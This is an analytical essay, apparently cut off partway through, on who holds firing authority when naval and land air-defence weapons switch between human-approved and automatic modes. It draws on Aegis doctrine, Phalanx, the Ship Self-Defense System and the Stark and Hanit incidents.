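# Who Decides When a Weapon May Fire by Itself: Operator-Invoked and System-Invoked Changes of Engagement Authority

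## What it means for a weapon to change who decides to fire

Many weapons that defend warships, bases and cities against missiles and aircraft can run in more than one mode. In one mode a person approves each shot, in another the machine selects the target and fires unless somebody stops it, and there may be settings in between. Engagement authority is the power to decide that a weapon fires at a given target, so a change of mode can move that power from a person to a machine or back. The weapon may allow only the operator to change the mode, or it may also be able to change the mode by itself when the threat is too fast or the crew too busy.

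The American destroyer USS Carney left Florida in September 2023 and spent months in the Red Sea shooting down missiles and drones that the Houthi movement launched from Yemen. Its crew had "mere seconds" to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles, according to Task & Purpose, and Stancy's *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment* describes "a handful of breaths" in which to decide whether and how to answer. Suppose a crew in that position has set its weapons so that a person must approve every shot, and missiles begin to arrive faster than the officer at the console can assess them. The officer is still checking the second missile when the fourth comes inside the interceptors' minimum range, where they can no longer stop it. Someone could have switched the weapons to automatic a minute earlier, but everyone with the power to do so was occupied with the incoming missiles.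 Should the weapons have been able to switch themselves to automatic?

In 1988, W. B. Rouse, an early researcher on automation that adjusts to its user, gave the main argument for letting a system decide when to take over from its operator. As Inagaki (2003) recounts it in *Adaptive Automation*, people need help most when they have the least attention to spare for requesting it, and anyone with enough attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the job unaided. Inagaki gives two reasons against this. Computers can fail because of faulty hardware, software or data, so a person who knows that the computer may take over has to watch it while doing the original work. And human-centred automation, a widely held design principle, gives the person the final say. Rouse was thinking of cockpits, where the aid mostly flies or navigates. For weapons, it also matters whether an overloaded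 person who may be unable to ask for help at that moment could have arranged for it an hour before, and Rouse's argument doesn't settle that.

### The steps of an engagement

An engagement begins when a sensor detects an object. A computer joins successive detections into a track, the record of one object in the ship's combat system. A person or a program then identifies the object, assigns a weapon to it, fires, and assesses whether the shot worked. In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, de Greef and Arciszewski divide the middle of this sequence more finely. Classification determines the type of craft, identification determines whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile, and threat assessment determines how much danger it poses, since a hostile craft may not be about to attack. Firing is a small part of the process. An officer who approves a shot at a track that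 the computer has already labelled hostile is relying on that label, and may have no time to check it.

A mode is a setting that fixes which of these steps the machine does alone and which need a person. Engineers often describe the split with a scale of levels of automation. The best-known scale, which Inagaki gives in a version by Thomas Sheridan, has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person. Most of the argument about weapons concerns levels 5 and 6. At level 5, called management by consent, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6, called management by exception, the computer gives the person a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. If a distracted officer doesn't respond, the weapon holds fire under management by consent but fires under management by exception.

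A single automation level for a whole weapon can be misleading, because the machine may do nearly everything at one step and very little at another. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of control interfaces for uncrewed naval boats with four naval experts, who preferred high automation for gathering and interpreting data and more human control over choosing and carrying out sensitive actions. The sample is small, though the preference is hardly surprising. The design that followed has a "human-approved" setting for safety-critical actions, which lets the machine act either after explicit approval or after a visible veto clock runs out. The second route is management by exception, despite the setting's name. Planners can also "hard-lock" a critical task to this setting so that nobody can make it autonomous during the mission, but as described, the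 lock does not prevent the machine from acting when the clock runs out. What happens when nobody answers is therefore a safer guide to who holds engagement authority in a given mode than the mode's name.

### Who may change the mode

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army by Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), distinguishes adaptable automation, in which only the person can change the division of work during use, from adaptive automation, in which the machine can. It also repeats Rouse's point that adaptable systems give another task to a pilot who may already have too many.

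Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a US Navy report, defines adaptive automation as automation that can turn itself on or off "with or without the explicit consent" of the operator, so a system need not ask first to count as adaptive. According to Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, the usual view among designers at the time was that the pilot should consent to whatever level of automation the system took on. In the Pilot's Associate, an American military project for an intelligent cockpit, the system was meant to act without consent only where a failure to act would have immediate, dire consequences. An incoming missile fits that exception well, so in air defence acting without consent could easily become the normal case.

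Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, calls the power to decide when automation comes on "invocation authority." There are four possibilities for a change of mode.

| How the shift starts | If nobody responds | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| A person commands it | The mode stays as it was | Operator-invoked |
| The machine proposes it and a person approves | The mode stays as it was | Operator-invoked, at the machine's prompting |
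| The machine announces it and a person may veto | The mode changes when the time runs out | System-invoked |
| The machine shifts and then reports | The mode has already changed | System-invoked |

An operator-invoked shift is a change of mode that happens only when a person commands it, and approving a proposal counts as a command. A system-invoked shift is one the machine makes on its own when a measured condition, the trigger, is met. A shift that a person can veto is still system-invoked, because it takes effect even if the person never sees the message announcing it.

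Consent and exception can therefore apply both to shots and to changes of mode, and the two settings need not match. A weapon might need approval for every shot but switch to automatic mode unless someone objects within ten seconds. Its manual could truthfully describe a mode in which a person approves each engagement, but an officer who missed a single prompt would lose the decision over every shot that followed.

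*Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) distinguishes authority, which is control over how a task gets done, from responsibility for how it turns out. Authority can move without responsibility, so a commander may still have to answer for a shot after the machine has taken over the decision to fire.

### What sets off a shift

Researchers have proposed five kinds of trigger, which de Greef and Arciszewski describe in turn.

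Critical events are the simplest triggers. The designer names an event that endangers the mission, and the machine changes the division of work when its sensors detect it. Parasuraman and colleagues give the example of a surface-to-air missile detected within a critical distance of an aircraft. The machine then acts without the pilot under what they call emergency logic, or prepares everything and leaves the final decision to the pilot under executive logic. Such triggers are easy to build and can follow existing tactics, but they go off whether or not the crew is overloaded.

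The second kind of trigger measures how well the operator is performing. In the laboratory, experimenters often do this by adding a side task and watching for slips, which is hardly possible on a warship in action. The machine also cannot react until performance has dropped. *Teaming with Technology*, which pools results across studies, found risks where switching of this kind was opaque or badly timed. Instead of using a side task, de Greef and Arciszewski propose that the machine keep its own picture of every track alongside the crew's. If the two pictures increasingly diverge, or the crew reacts slowly to alerts about the differences, the machine treats this as a sign that the crew is falling behind. They concede that either measure alone is unreliable, since such events are sparse and reaction times vary widely. A worse problem for a weapon is that the method counts disagreement against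 the crew. If the computer has mislabelled a group of friendly aircraft and the crew has identified them correctly, the crew will look overloaded and the machine will take over some of its work.

Bodily signals such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity can be measured continuously, but they lag behind a rising load. An operator can also compensate with extra effort, and so show every sign of strain while performing well.

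A model of the operator can estimate workload from the situation, without sensors on the body. De Greef and Arciszewski tested one version on eighteen students who played a ship's operator in three scenarios, with 9, 19 and 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 and 16 behaved in a hostile way. The students rated their workload from one to five every 100 seconds, and the ratings rose significantly from each scenario to the next. So the number and type of tracks are a fair measure of how busy people feel. A trigger also needs a threshold at which a trained crew stops coping, which the experiment did not provide.

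The last option is to combine these measures so that one can correct another. De Greef and Arciszewski favour combining performance with modelled load and using a separate mechanism for critical events.

They keep that mechanism separate because it does a different job. Global aiding, in their terms, relieves a crew that has too much to do. Local aiding deals with a single object, such as a hostile missile that the crew has not engaged by the time it reaches a set distance. The crew may have plenty of capacity and simply have missed the missile, or, as the two researchers note, the operator may be "postponing a decision with potentially far-reaching consequences". The second possibility deserves more weight than they give it, because a range trigger responds the same way whether the crew has overlooked a track or is holding fire because it suspects the track is an airliner.

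### Shifts, automatic shots and rules set in advance

Arguments about automatic weapons often fail to distinguish between a change of mode, a shot that the machine fires within a mode, and permission that a person gives beforehand. Suppose a captain switches a gun to automatic at noon, and ten minutes later it fires at a missile without further human input. The captain invoked the change of mode at noon, and the later shot was automatic but did not change the mode. Showing that a weapon fires by itself therefore does not show that it can switch itself to automatic.

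Advance authorisation is harder to classify. A person switches on, beforehand, a rule that lets the machine fire when stated conditions are met. In a warship's combat system, this is a doctrine statement, an if-then rule such as "if a track comes from this sector, above this speed and inside this range, engage it". If the captain activates the rule at noon and no track meets its conditions until 12:10, the ship fires at 12:10.

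This looks operator-invoked at noon, when a person chose the rule and switched it on, but system-invoked at ten past, when a sensor reading let the ship fire without waiting for people to approve its shots. Parasuraman and colleagues take the later viewpoint. They classify such rules as adaptive automation because the machine takes over only if the event occurs. One of their examples is Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defence system, whose rules the ship's commander sets before combat. Someone arguing that a human always turns the automation on could cite the same system.

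Doctrine statements and workload triggers are both rules that the machine follows, but they differ in their conditions and in how much they permit. A doctrine statement describes a kind of target that the captain has considered and judged the ship should shoot at. A trigger based on workload is a system-invoked shift, which Inagaki also writes as a rule that hands the function to the automation if a critical event occurs. Its condition describes the crew, and once it has moved the weapon to automatic, the machine may engage whatever arrives next under rules that nobody has reconsidered for the occasion.

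Operator-invoked and system-invoked changes can also combine. A captain might switch on a rule that moves the ship to automatic whenever more than twenty unidentified tracks appear. The captain has authorised that shift, but it is still system-invoked, because the machine makes it when the count is reached and the captain has not judged any particular kind of target. How close an advance rule comes to a real human decision depends on how narrowly it describes the target, how long it stays in force, and whether the person who set it could foresee which targets it would cover. Parasuraman and colleagues report that designers deliberately kept the rule bases small and unsophisticated so that planners could understand them, but warn that the rules might still interact in unforeseen ways.

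### Shifts back to the person

The changes described so far all move work to the machine. Work must also return to the person, and the trigger for returning it need not be the reverse of the one that moved it. One of Inagaki's sample rules returns a function to the person when workload falls below a set value, to prevent boredom and inattention. A machine may also hand back control when it meets something it cannot handle, and may then issue a takeover request, which demands that a person resume control within a set time. Feigh and colleagues observe that researchers have studied what switches automation on more than what switches it off, although unexpected autopilot disengagements have caused aviation accidents.

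Wrongly shifting authority to the machine can produce a shot that no person would have approved, while wrongly shifting it to the crew can leave a missile with nobody dealing with it, because the crew believes the machine still is. Either way, the crew needs mode awareness, which means knowing which mode the machine is in and what it will do next. Without it, crews are open to automation surprise, in which the machine does something its operator neither commanded nor expected. Van Tuijn and colleagues list this kind of confusion among the drawbacks of their own design, even though planners configure its modes before the mission starts. A weapon that changes mode by itself has to notify people who, if the trigger worked as intended, were already too busy to take in anything more.

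## Aegis and Phalanx: warship defences that crews switch to automatic

Weapons that can select a target and fire at it without further approval have existed for decades and are widespread. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found in 2017 that at least 89 countries had automatic air defences. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the US Navy's Aegis and Phalanx among the systems that have had this ability for decades. In the published descriptions of these weapons, a person turns on the automatic setting, but who that person is and how much the choice covers vary considerably.

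### Aegis doctrine and who controls it

Aegis links a warship's radar to its missiles and other weapons. In CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, a talk at a Washington think tank, Rear Admiral Tom Druggan says Aegis came about because the Navy recognised that its older weapons could not stop many cruise missiles attacking a group of ships almost at once. In the Navy's own outline, given in *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), operators select a weapon once a target is being tracked, and the system calculates when and where to intercept it.

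Aegis crews can choose how much of the engagement sequence to hand over to the system. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, who visited the Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia for *Army of None* (2018), describes four settings. In the manual setting, the crew directs every engagement. Each of the other three takes effect when the captain activates a doctrine statement of that type.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do before a missile leaves |
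|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects | Direct the whole engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Finish the solution and decide to fire |
| Auto SM | Does more of the engagement | Take a positive action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the rule | Nothing, though a person can intervene to stop it |

Despite its name, Auto SM is management by consent. Only Auto-Special is management by exception, and SIPRI reports that the Navy reserves full automatic operation for defending the ship against anti-ship cruise missiles. A ship can use different settings at once because each doctrine statement covers its own kind of threat. For example, a captain can have Auto SM active for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning.

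Real Aegis rules are hard to find, but *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) includes a sample from a related Navy system that shows what such rules contain. An invented rule with similar conditions might read: "If an air track is not identified as friendly, is within 15 nautical miles, flies below 500 feet at more than 450 knots, and will pass within one mile of the ship, fire two missiles at it."

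Suppose the captain has activated this rule as Auto-Special. A track appears 12 miles out at 80 feet and 560 knots, on course to pass within a few hundred yards of the ship, and it sends no friendly identification signal. It meets every condition, so the ship fires. Another unidentified track is also 12 miles away and heading straight for the ship, but at 9,000 feet and 330 knots and climbing, as an airliner might be soon after take-off. It fails the height and speed conditions, so the computer leaves it to the crew, who can still shoot at it. The rule handles both tracks well, but a friendly fighter with a broken transponder, returning low and fast past the ship, would also meet every condition, and the ship would fire at it.

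According to Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the training centre when Scharre visited, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors starts drafting the rules months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region and the expected missions. The captain approves the rules. Only the captain may activate them, unless he or she delegates that power in writing to the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's defence during a watch. When the ship reaches its area, the crew tests the rules against real traffic, with the weapons disabled, to see whether anything there would trigger the rules.

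Galluch kept some rules for ordinary conditions and others for saturation, when there are more incoming threats than a watch of ten or twelve people can follow. He grouped the saturation rules so that one button activated them all, after testing how they overlapped. This partly answers Rouse's worry that overloaded people cannot spare the attention to ask for help, because asking takes only one press. Someone must still notice in time that the rules are needed, and because Galluch was content to sail for months with no doctrine active, that task falls to the crew.

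Scharre watched Galluch's team run through the settings in a simulator. A manual shot took well under a minute, Semi-Auto took less than half as long, and Auto-Special launched the missiles within a few seconds. Because a crew that approves each shot can also fire quickly, a fast response is weak evidence of which setting a ship was using. Accounts of the Red Sea fighting since 2023 describe crews with seconds to respond to a missile, which is consistent with either Auto-Special or a well-prepared crew pressing the button.

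### The firing key

A doctrine statement cannot launch a weapon until someone inserts a key, called the Fire Inhibit Switch, and turns it from red to green. Until then, the ship's weapons have no electrical supply, so no software can fire them. In Scharre's demonstration of Auto-Special, the key stayed at red until Galluch ordered it turned, and the tactical action officer turned it back as soon as the missile had launched. In another run, the crew destroyed the simulated missile in flight after the computer had fired it.

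The crew in the simulator used the most automatic setting but kept control of the power supply, so the machine had engagement authority only for the seconds the key was green. That suits a single simulated target. In a raid from several directions, which Auto-Special exists for, a crew would presumably have to leave the key at green, and the person holding it would be supervising shots too fast to assess one by one.

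Decades-old Navy training slides make the same distinction between the software's setting and the weapon's ability to fire. *Weapon Posture 1* allows the commander to set a ship's fire-control system to track and engage automatically, but according to its notes, no weapon can fire from that posture until operators take further action. In the most restrictive posture, described in *Weapon Posture 3*, the captain personally controls the firing devices, and the ship may need several hours to become ready. The postures also limit how much the captain decides alone. According to *Weapon System Postures*, the commander of a group of ships can use them to order all the ships into a known state of readiness. These restrictions are mainly for peacetime, and according to the slides, ships are expected to drop them when tension rises.

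### Phalanx

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship at close range if a missile gets past the ship's other defences. One radar searches for objects and another tracks them. According to SIPRI, the gun's computer then assesses the threat by checking whether the object is getting closer, whether it will hit the ship if it keeps to its predicted path, and whether its speed is within set limits. The crew can adjust the speed limits, and the gun will not engage anything outside them.

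A track that passes is handled through management by consent in the manual setting and management by exception in the automatic setting. SIPRI assumes that guns of this type normally run in automatic because they are the last line of defence. It could not confirm this because militaries publish too little about their rules of engagement for SIPRI to compare one system with another.

The cruise missile from the Aegis example would pass all three parts of the test. The airliner would fail if its path led over the ship rather than into it, and might also fail on speed. But the test does not check identity, and SIPRI notes that electronic friend-or-foe checks are uncommon on such guns. An Aegis rule can limit automatic fire by specifying what a target must be, whereas Phalanx's fire is limited only because few objects fly straight at a warship at several hundred knots. An officer who switches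 Phalanx to automatic is therefore relying on nothing friendly doing so.

Two well-known accidents happened after crews had set the gun to fire by itself. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was near the battleship USS Missouri when Iraqi forces launched an anti-ship missile. Missouri fired chaff, clouds of metallised strips that draw a missile's radar away from the ship. By the usual account, Jarrett's Phalanx was acquiring targets automatically, locked on to the chaff and fired a burst, and several rounds hit Missouri but killed no one. None of the three questions concerns what lies behind a target, so a crew that switches to automatic near other ships has to consider that itself. Jarrett's crew had to do so while dealing with a missile attack.

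In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft during an exercise in the Pacific. The aircraft was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx gun to practise on. Both aviators ejected and survived. The inquiry reportedly blamed an officer who gave the order to fire while the A-6 was still within the gun's range. If so, a person allowed the gun to fire too early, and the gun then engaged the aircraft instead of the target. The gun did not change its own mode. Having a person make that change protects people only if that person can foresee what the gun will treat as a target.

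### The Ship Self-Defense System

The Navy's carriers and large amphibious ships use the Ship Self-Defense System, which joins their separate radars, guns, missiles and decoys into one defence. It can either display a recommendation to engage or carry it out automatically.

The designers wanted the automatic option because a raid leaves little time and one engagement per missile is seldom enough. Prengaman and colleagues calculate that if each engagement stops a missile with probability p, and the ship has time for m engagements against each of n missiles, it stops them all with probability (1 − (1 − p)^m)^n. With p at 80 per cent and four missiles, the ship stops all four 41 per cent of the time with one engagement each, 85 per cent with two and 97 per cent with three. A person typically needs about 15 seconds to decide, and that delay can leave time for one fewer engagement or for none.

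Prengaman and colleagues give a sample doctrine statement that shows how finely officers can divide engagement authority. It sets missiles and the Phalanx gun to automatic against radar-detected air tracks flying at 500 knots or more, and authorises two missiles. The decoys may respond to an air track from any sensor at any speed, but they are only semi-automatic. These looser conditions may explain why the decoys are not fully automatic, which is otherwise odd because they are the least dangerous of the three. The statement also sets the identity threshold at "unknown", so the ship can fire on a track that nobody has identified as hostile. The statement is only an example, but Navy engineers evidently thought it a natural one.

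Officers can also choose how much evidence the system needs before it acts. A statement with a "Normal" response requires a better-confirmed track than one with a "Sensitive" response. In a bad situation, officers may prefer "Sensitive" and accept a somewhat higher chance of firing at nothing. This operator-invoked change makes the weapon quicker to fire, but the weapon stays on automatic throughout.

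### Why false engagements must be years apart

Thomas, Bailey and colleagues (2001), in *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration*, state that automatic self-defence requires the average time between false engagements to be "many, many years". The acceptable rate depends on which action the system takes by mistake. In Prengaman and colleagues' table, the system may wrongly recommend an engagement once in x hours, wrongly fire the gun automatically once in 10x hours, and wrongly fire missiles automatically once in 100x hours. The value of x is secret. A person can reject a mistaken recommendation but may have no time to stop a mistaken automatic launch.

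The requirement looks less extreme given how long such a system might be switched on. Twelve ships of one amphibious class were due to have it by the end of 2001. If all twelve ran it in automatic all year, and each fired at a nonexistent target once a year on average, there would be about one false engagement a month across the class. Even at one per ship in a hundred years, the class would have one roughly every eight years. Strictness also matters because, as Prengaman and colleagues warn, firing at objects that are not there quickly destroys a commander's confidence and may stop crews from using the automatic modes at all.

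To meet the requirement, the system scores each track's quality as the base-ten logarithm of the average number of hours between false tracks of that quality. One of the ship's radars falsely produces a certain kind of new track once every 24 hours, so a track of that kind starts with a score of 1.38. The thresholds for firing are fixed in advance. For example, a rate of one false engagement in a hundred years, or 876,000 hours, corresponds to a score of 5.94.

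Later radar returns raise the score if they fall where the track should be, and they raise it more when a stray return is less likely to land there by chance. Thomas and colleagues calculate the probability of such a chance match as 1 − (1 − A/G)^N, where A is the size of the window in which the computer accepts a return, G is the size of the region around the ship and N is the number of returns in that region on each sweep. With 100 returns and a window that covers a thousandth of the region, the probability is about 10 per cent. Each matching return then makes a false track roughly ten times less likely and adds about one point to the score. On these figures, the track needs five more returns before the ship may fire. A rotating radar takes several seconds to complete each sweep, so the system can point a faster fire-control radar at the object to collect these returns sooner.

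This method tests whether an object exists, not whether it is an enemy. The quality score does nothing to prevent firing at friendly forces, which Prengaman and colleagues treat as a separate and very serious error that needs its own identification technology. The airliner that USS Vincennes shot down in 1988 was a real track. A captain who knows that false engagements are many years apart can therefore expect the system to fire at phantoms only rarely, but still knows very little about the risk of shooting down an airliner.

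### Point defences on land and on vehicles

Land-based systems raise the same question with more bystanders nearby. C-RAM, the land version of Phalanx, protects bases against rockets and mortar shells. It engages only incoming projectiles, whereas the naval gun can also fire at small boats. SIPRI attributes the difference to the greater risk of hitting the wrong thing on land. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each rocket will land and may recommend letting it fall if it threatens nothing of value. Whether operators of Iron Dome and the American Patriot approve each launch or let the system fire by itself depends on how imminent the threat is and on the circumstances. SIPRI finds that, in general, a commander decides whether to activate an air defence system and can stop it at any time. It gives no standard period after which automatic operation must end.

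Active protection systems on armoured vehicles leave even less room for human decisions, because they fire at an anti-tank missile or rocket in the last moments before it hits. All 17 models that SIPRI examined detect, select and engage targets by themselves. By one estimate in its survey, a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the launcher is at least 400 metres away. The crew has no time to approve individual shots, so it decides only whether to have the system on. It can override the system or shut it down, and presumably leaves it running for as long as it expects to come under fire. Israel's Trophy reportedly shuts itself down if it is mounted on an uncrewed vehicle and loses contact with the remote operator. That is a system-invoked change toward less automatic firing, and it leaves the vehicle without the system's protection.

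Before a weapon reaches its crew, customers can decide whether it may fire by itself. The South Korean company DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II sentry gun, which is unrelated to the Navy's Aegis, to detect, warn and shoot people by itself. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then fire it by hand. According to DODAAM, all its users had chosen that mode. This choice is easier for a gun guarding a fence than for one defending against cruise missiles, because there is more time to respond.

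### Whether any fielded weapon raises its own mode

None of these accounts describes a fielded weapon that switches itself from needing a person's approval for each shot to firing without it. Work (2021) writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that Aegis and Patriot have automatic modes for raids that would overwhelm their operators, and that a human activates these modes. Work was the US deputy secretary of defense until 2017, so he was well placed to know. But the details of these settings are mostly secret, and a weapon that can switch itself could exist without the public knowing.

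The closest thing to an exception is an older missile-control program. In 1991, Roe's *An Operational Computer Program to Control Self Defense Surface Missile System Operations* described software that the Navy was about to install on ships armed with the Seasparrow missile. For each threat, the program used preset doctrine to choose a weapon, the number of missiles and whether to assign the target automatically or semi-automatically. The doctrine took account of factors including the rules of engagement and how many threats each weapon was already handling. The program therefore selected its own level of automation for each target, and a heavier raid could affect the selection. But this selection applied to assigning a target to a weapon. Roe says that the weapon's firing officer controlled the engagement itself, and operators could override the program in any mode, although the system could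 also run from detection to firing without them.

Aegis doctrine allows something similar. If a captain has activated Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for low, fast tracks close to the ship, an unidentified aircraft that dives and accelerates could move from the first rule to the second. The power to fire at it would then pass from the crew to the computer without anyone touching a control. The captain authorised this in advance, and the ship's settings have not changed. But to an officer still assessing the aircraft, it would seem much as if the weapon had switched itself to automatic.

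Roe also reported that some operators were severely overloaded, and that the project was considering using artificial intelligence to make key changes to doctrine as conditions changed. The machine would then have changed the rules as well as applied them. In later public descriptions, people set the rules. A Navy specification for technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, refers to crews inserting doctrine by hand to adjust the system's automatic reactions. On the Aegis ships that Scharre describes, the captain has to activate the doctrine.

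## Stark, Vincennes, Hanit and Gettysburg: errors while the crew held the decision

If only people can switch a weapon to automatic mode, that mode stays off whenever nobody sees a reason to turn it on. This happened aboard the American frigate USS Stark in 1987 and the Israeli missile ship Hanit in 2006, and anti-ship missiles hit both. Crews can also fire when they should not. The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American fighter in 2024. A weapon able to change its own mode might have done better in some of these cases, depending on what triggered the change and what the weapon was then allowed to shoot at under its rules.

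### USS Stark, May 1987

Stark was patrolling the central Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq when an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at it, killing 37 of the crew. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal inquiry. The version of the inquiry's report that the U.S. Navy (2018) released leaves out his opinions but keeps a detailed account of what the crew did that evening.

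The crew had plenty of warning. Three days before the attack, headquarters told ships in the Gulf to expect more Iraqi attack flights, and two days later the captain attended a briefing about them. On the evening of the attack, another American ship reported the Mirage's position every few minutes. At 8:15 the captain told the tactical action officer to watch the aircraft closely.

| Local time | Events aboard and around Stark |
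|---|---|
| 8:50 p.m. | The Phalanx operator leaves for the toilet without telling the tactical action officer |
| 8:57 | The captain leaves the bridge for his cabin |
| 9:01 | The ship's own radar picks up the Mirage |
| 9:03 | With the Mirage 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asks to send a warning, and the tactical action officer tells him to wait |
| 9:05 | The Mirage turns toward the ship at 32.5 miles, and nobody notices |
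| 9:07 | The Mirage fires its first missile; the tactical action officer sees the turn and sends for the captain, whom nobody can find |
| 9:08 | The Mirage fires its second missile; Stark radios its first warnings, and a sailor goes up on deck to arm the chaff launchers |
| 9:09 | The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later |

Phalanx was in stand-by for the whole attack, and nobody switched it even to its manual anti-air mode. The ship also had missiles and a 76-millimetre gun, but fired neither. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*, however, reports that the captain said he had Phalanx in a manual mode, and a U.S. Naval Institute timeline has the crew putting it in stand-by at 9:08. Sharp's finding that it was in stand-by throughout seems safer because it came from formal hearings. If the captain did think Phalanx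 was in manual, he was mistaken about the state of his ship's last defence.

The tactical action officer could have had the gun readied at any point. The executive officer, the ship's second in command, had written authority to direct or replace him in an emergency. He came in at 9:04 on an administrative matter and did not find out what was going on. Three minutes later, he was sitting at the weapons control console when a junior officer needed it.

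The Stark's watch did not act because they expected the Mirage to fly past. They were preparing to record the encounter for a required report. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that they also judged the aircraft's radar to be searching rather than aiming a weapon. The tactical action officer thought the ship was at "white", the lowest level of air warning, while the captain thought it was at "yellow", one level higher.

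Rouse's argument about overloaded people doesn't fit Stark's watch, which was not especially busy, so a trigger based on workload would probably not have activated. A trigger based on a critical event might have. The Exocet had a nominal range of 38 nautical miles, and the crew knew that the Mirage could carry it. If the aircraft closed steadily between 9:03 and 9:05, it came within that range at about 9:04, five minutes before the first hit. A rule that switched Phalanx to automatic at that point would also have done so for many harmless flights. This would have done little harm, because the gun reaches only about a mile and most aircraft would have passed well outside that.

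Changing the mode would not have been enough, though. The missiles came in about 30 degrees off the port bow, and the ship held its course. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, it never moved into a position from which Phalanx could fire. A wrongly connected wire also sometimes made the gun fail one of its tests. The captain knew about the failures but did not report them, partly because his combat systems officer had told him that the gun would work in an override setting. The crew had not test-fired it for eight weeks, and some wrongly believed they could do so only in approved gunnery areas. Software could not have armed the chaff launchers, because a sailor had to go outside to do it. To save Stark by itself, the machine would have needed control of both the steering and a working gun.

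An alarm at 9:04 might have achieved as much, since five minutes should be enough to turn a frigate and arming the chaff took 45 seconds. But the alarm would have gone to an officer who had known about the aircraft all evening and had just put off warning it away. Of the four incidents, Stark still best supports the case for a weapon that can switch itself on, because the crew failed to act on the information it needed despite having enough time.

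### Hanit, July 2006

Hanit was off Beirut on the evening of 14 July 2006 when Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, fired a C-802 anti-ship missile at it from the shore. The crew was preparing for the Sabbath meal. The missile killed four sailors, and the ship's command needed several hours to work out exactly what had happened.

The ship carried Barak, a missile system designed to intercept such weapons, but it was not active. Explanations for this changed over the following months. The first, given the day after the attack and reported by Greenberg in *Inquiry*, was that the navy had left Barak off because many Israeli planes were nearby and this type of system could automatically intercept any missile or aircraft that approached. According to an early account from the U.S. Naval Institute (2006), the ship's commander had apparently turned systems off for the same reason.

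About an hour before the attack on the Hanit, an officer switched off some of the ship's defences without telling the commander, according to Greenberg's *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat*. Brigadier General Nir Maor's inquiry later found that the commander had not known. The Jerusalem Post identifies the system as Barak. Defense News, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Don’t Blame the Ship*, reported that the officer had put the defences in stand-by, from which they could have been reactivated faster than from a shutdown. The crew had also kept a fault in one of the main radars from the commander.

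The commander could have ordered Barak back on but had no reason to think it was off. He also had little reason to check, because the navy did not believe that Hezbollah had such missiles. Military intelligence said it had passed on information about them in 2003. On the morning of the attack an officer raised the possibility again, and more senior officers dismissed it. The navy later reprimanded the commander and barred the officer who had switched off Barak from serving on its ships, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Halutz wont oust Navy officers*.

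Hanit's commander, and perhaps Stark's captain, lacked mode awareness even though the machine had changed nothing by itself. A display that showed the commander when somebody had put a missile defence in stand-by would have dealt with the problem on Hanit without giving the weapon any authority to fire.

Accounts differ on whether Barak would have stopped the missile if it had switched itself back on. Maor's panel thought that the attack should have been thwarted, according to The Jerusalem Post. The head of the navy, David Ben Bashat, disagreed. Two other Israeli ships had detected the missile and mistaken it for Israeli jets returning home, so he concluded that it would have hit Hanit even with every system running. Industry sources quoted by DefenceTalk's *Committee* insisted that any of the ship's four layers of defence could have stopped it if they had been on and working. Israeli companies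 had spent years and many millions of dollars developing Barak, so the industry had reason to defend it. Admiralty Trilogy's *Hanit Analysis*, written by wargame designers, has the missile arriving from directly astern, where a ship's own structure may obstruct some of its defences.

Ben Bashat's point about the other two ships matters more for a self-switching weapon than for the one Hanit had. If the trigger had relied on the kind of identification those ships made, it would have classified the missile as a friendly jet and left Barak off. A trigger that used only height, speed and heading might have responded to the missile, but at some risk to returning Israeli pilots.

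The crew could also have disabled the trigger, since anyone who switches off an automatic defence to protect friendly aircraft has the same reason to stop it from switching itself back on. A system-invoked shift would therefore have helped Hanit only if the crew could not disable it, or had not thought to, and if the navy accepted some risk to friendly aircraft every time a ship sailed under their flight paths. The navy seems unlikely to have accepted that risk in July 2006, because the missile threat had been dismissed as imaginary.

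### USS Vincennes, July 1988

Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf on 3 July 1988 when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas and flew toward it. The crew believed the Airbus was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack. Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles fired at it, and all 290 people aboard died.

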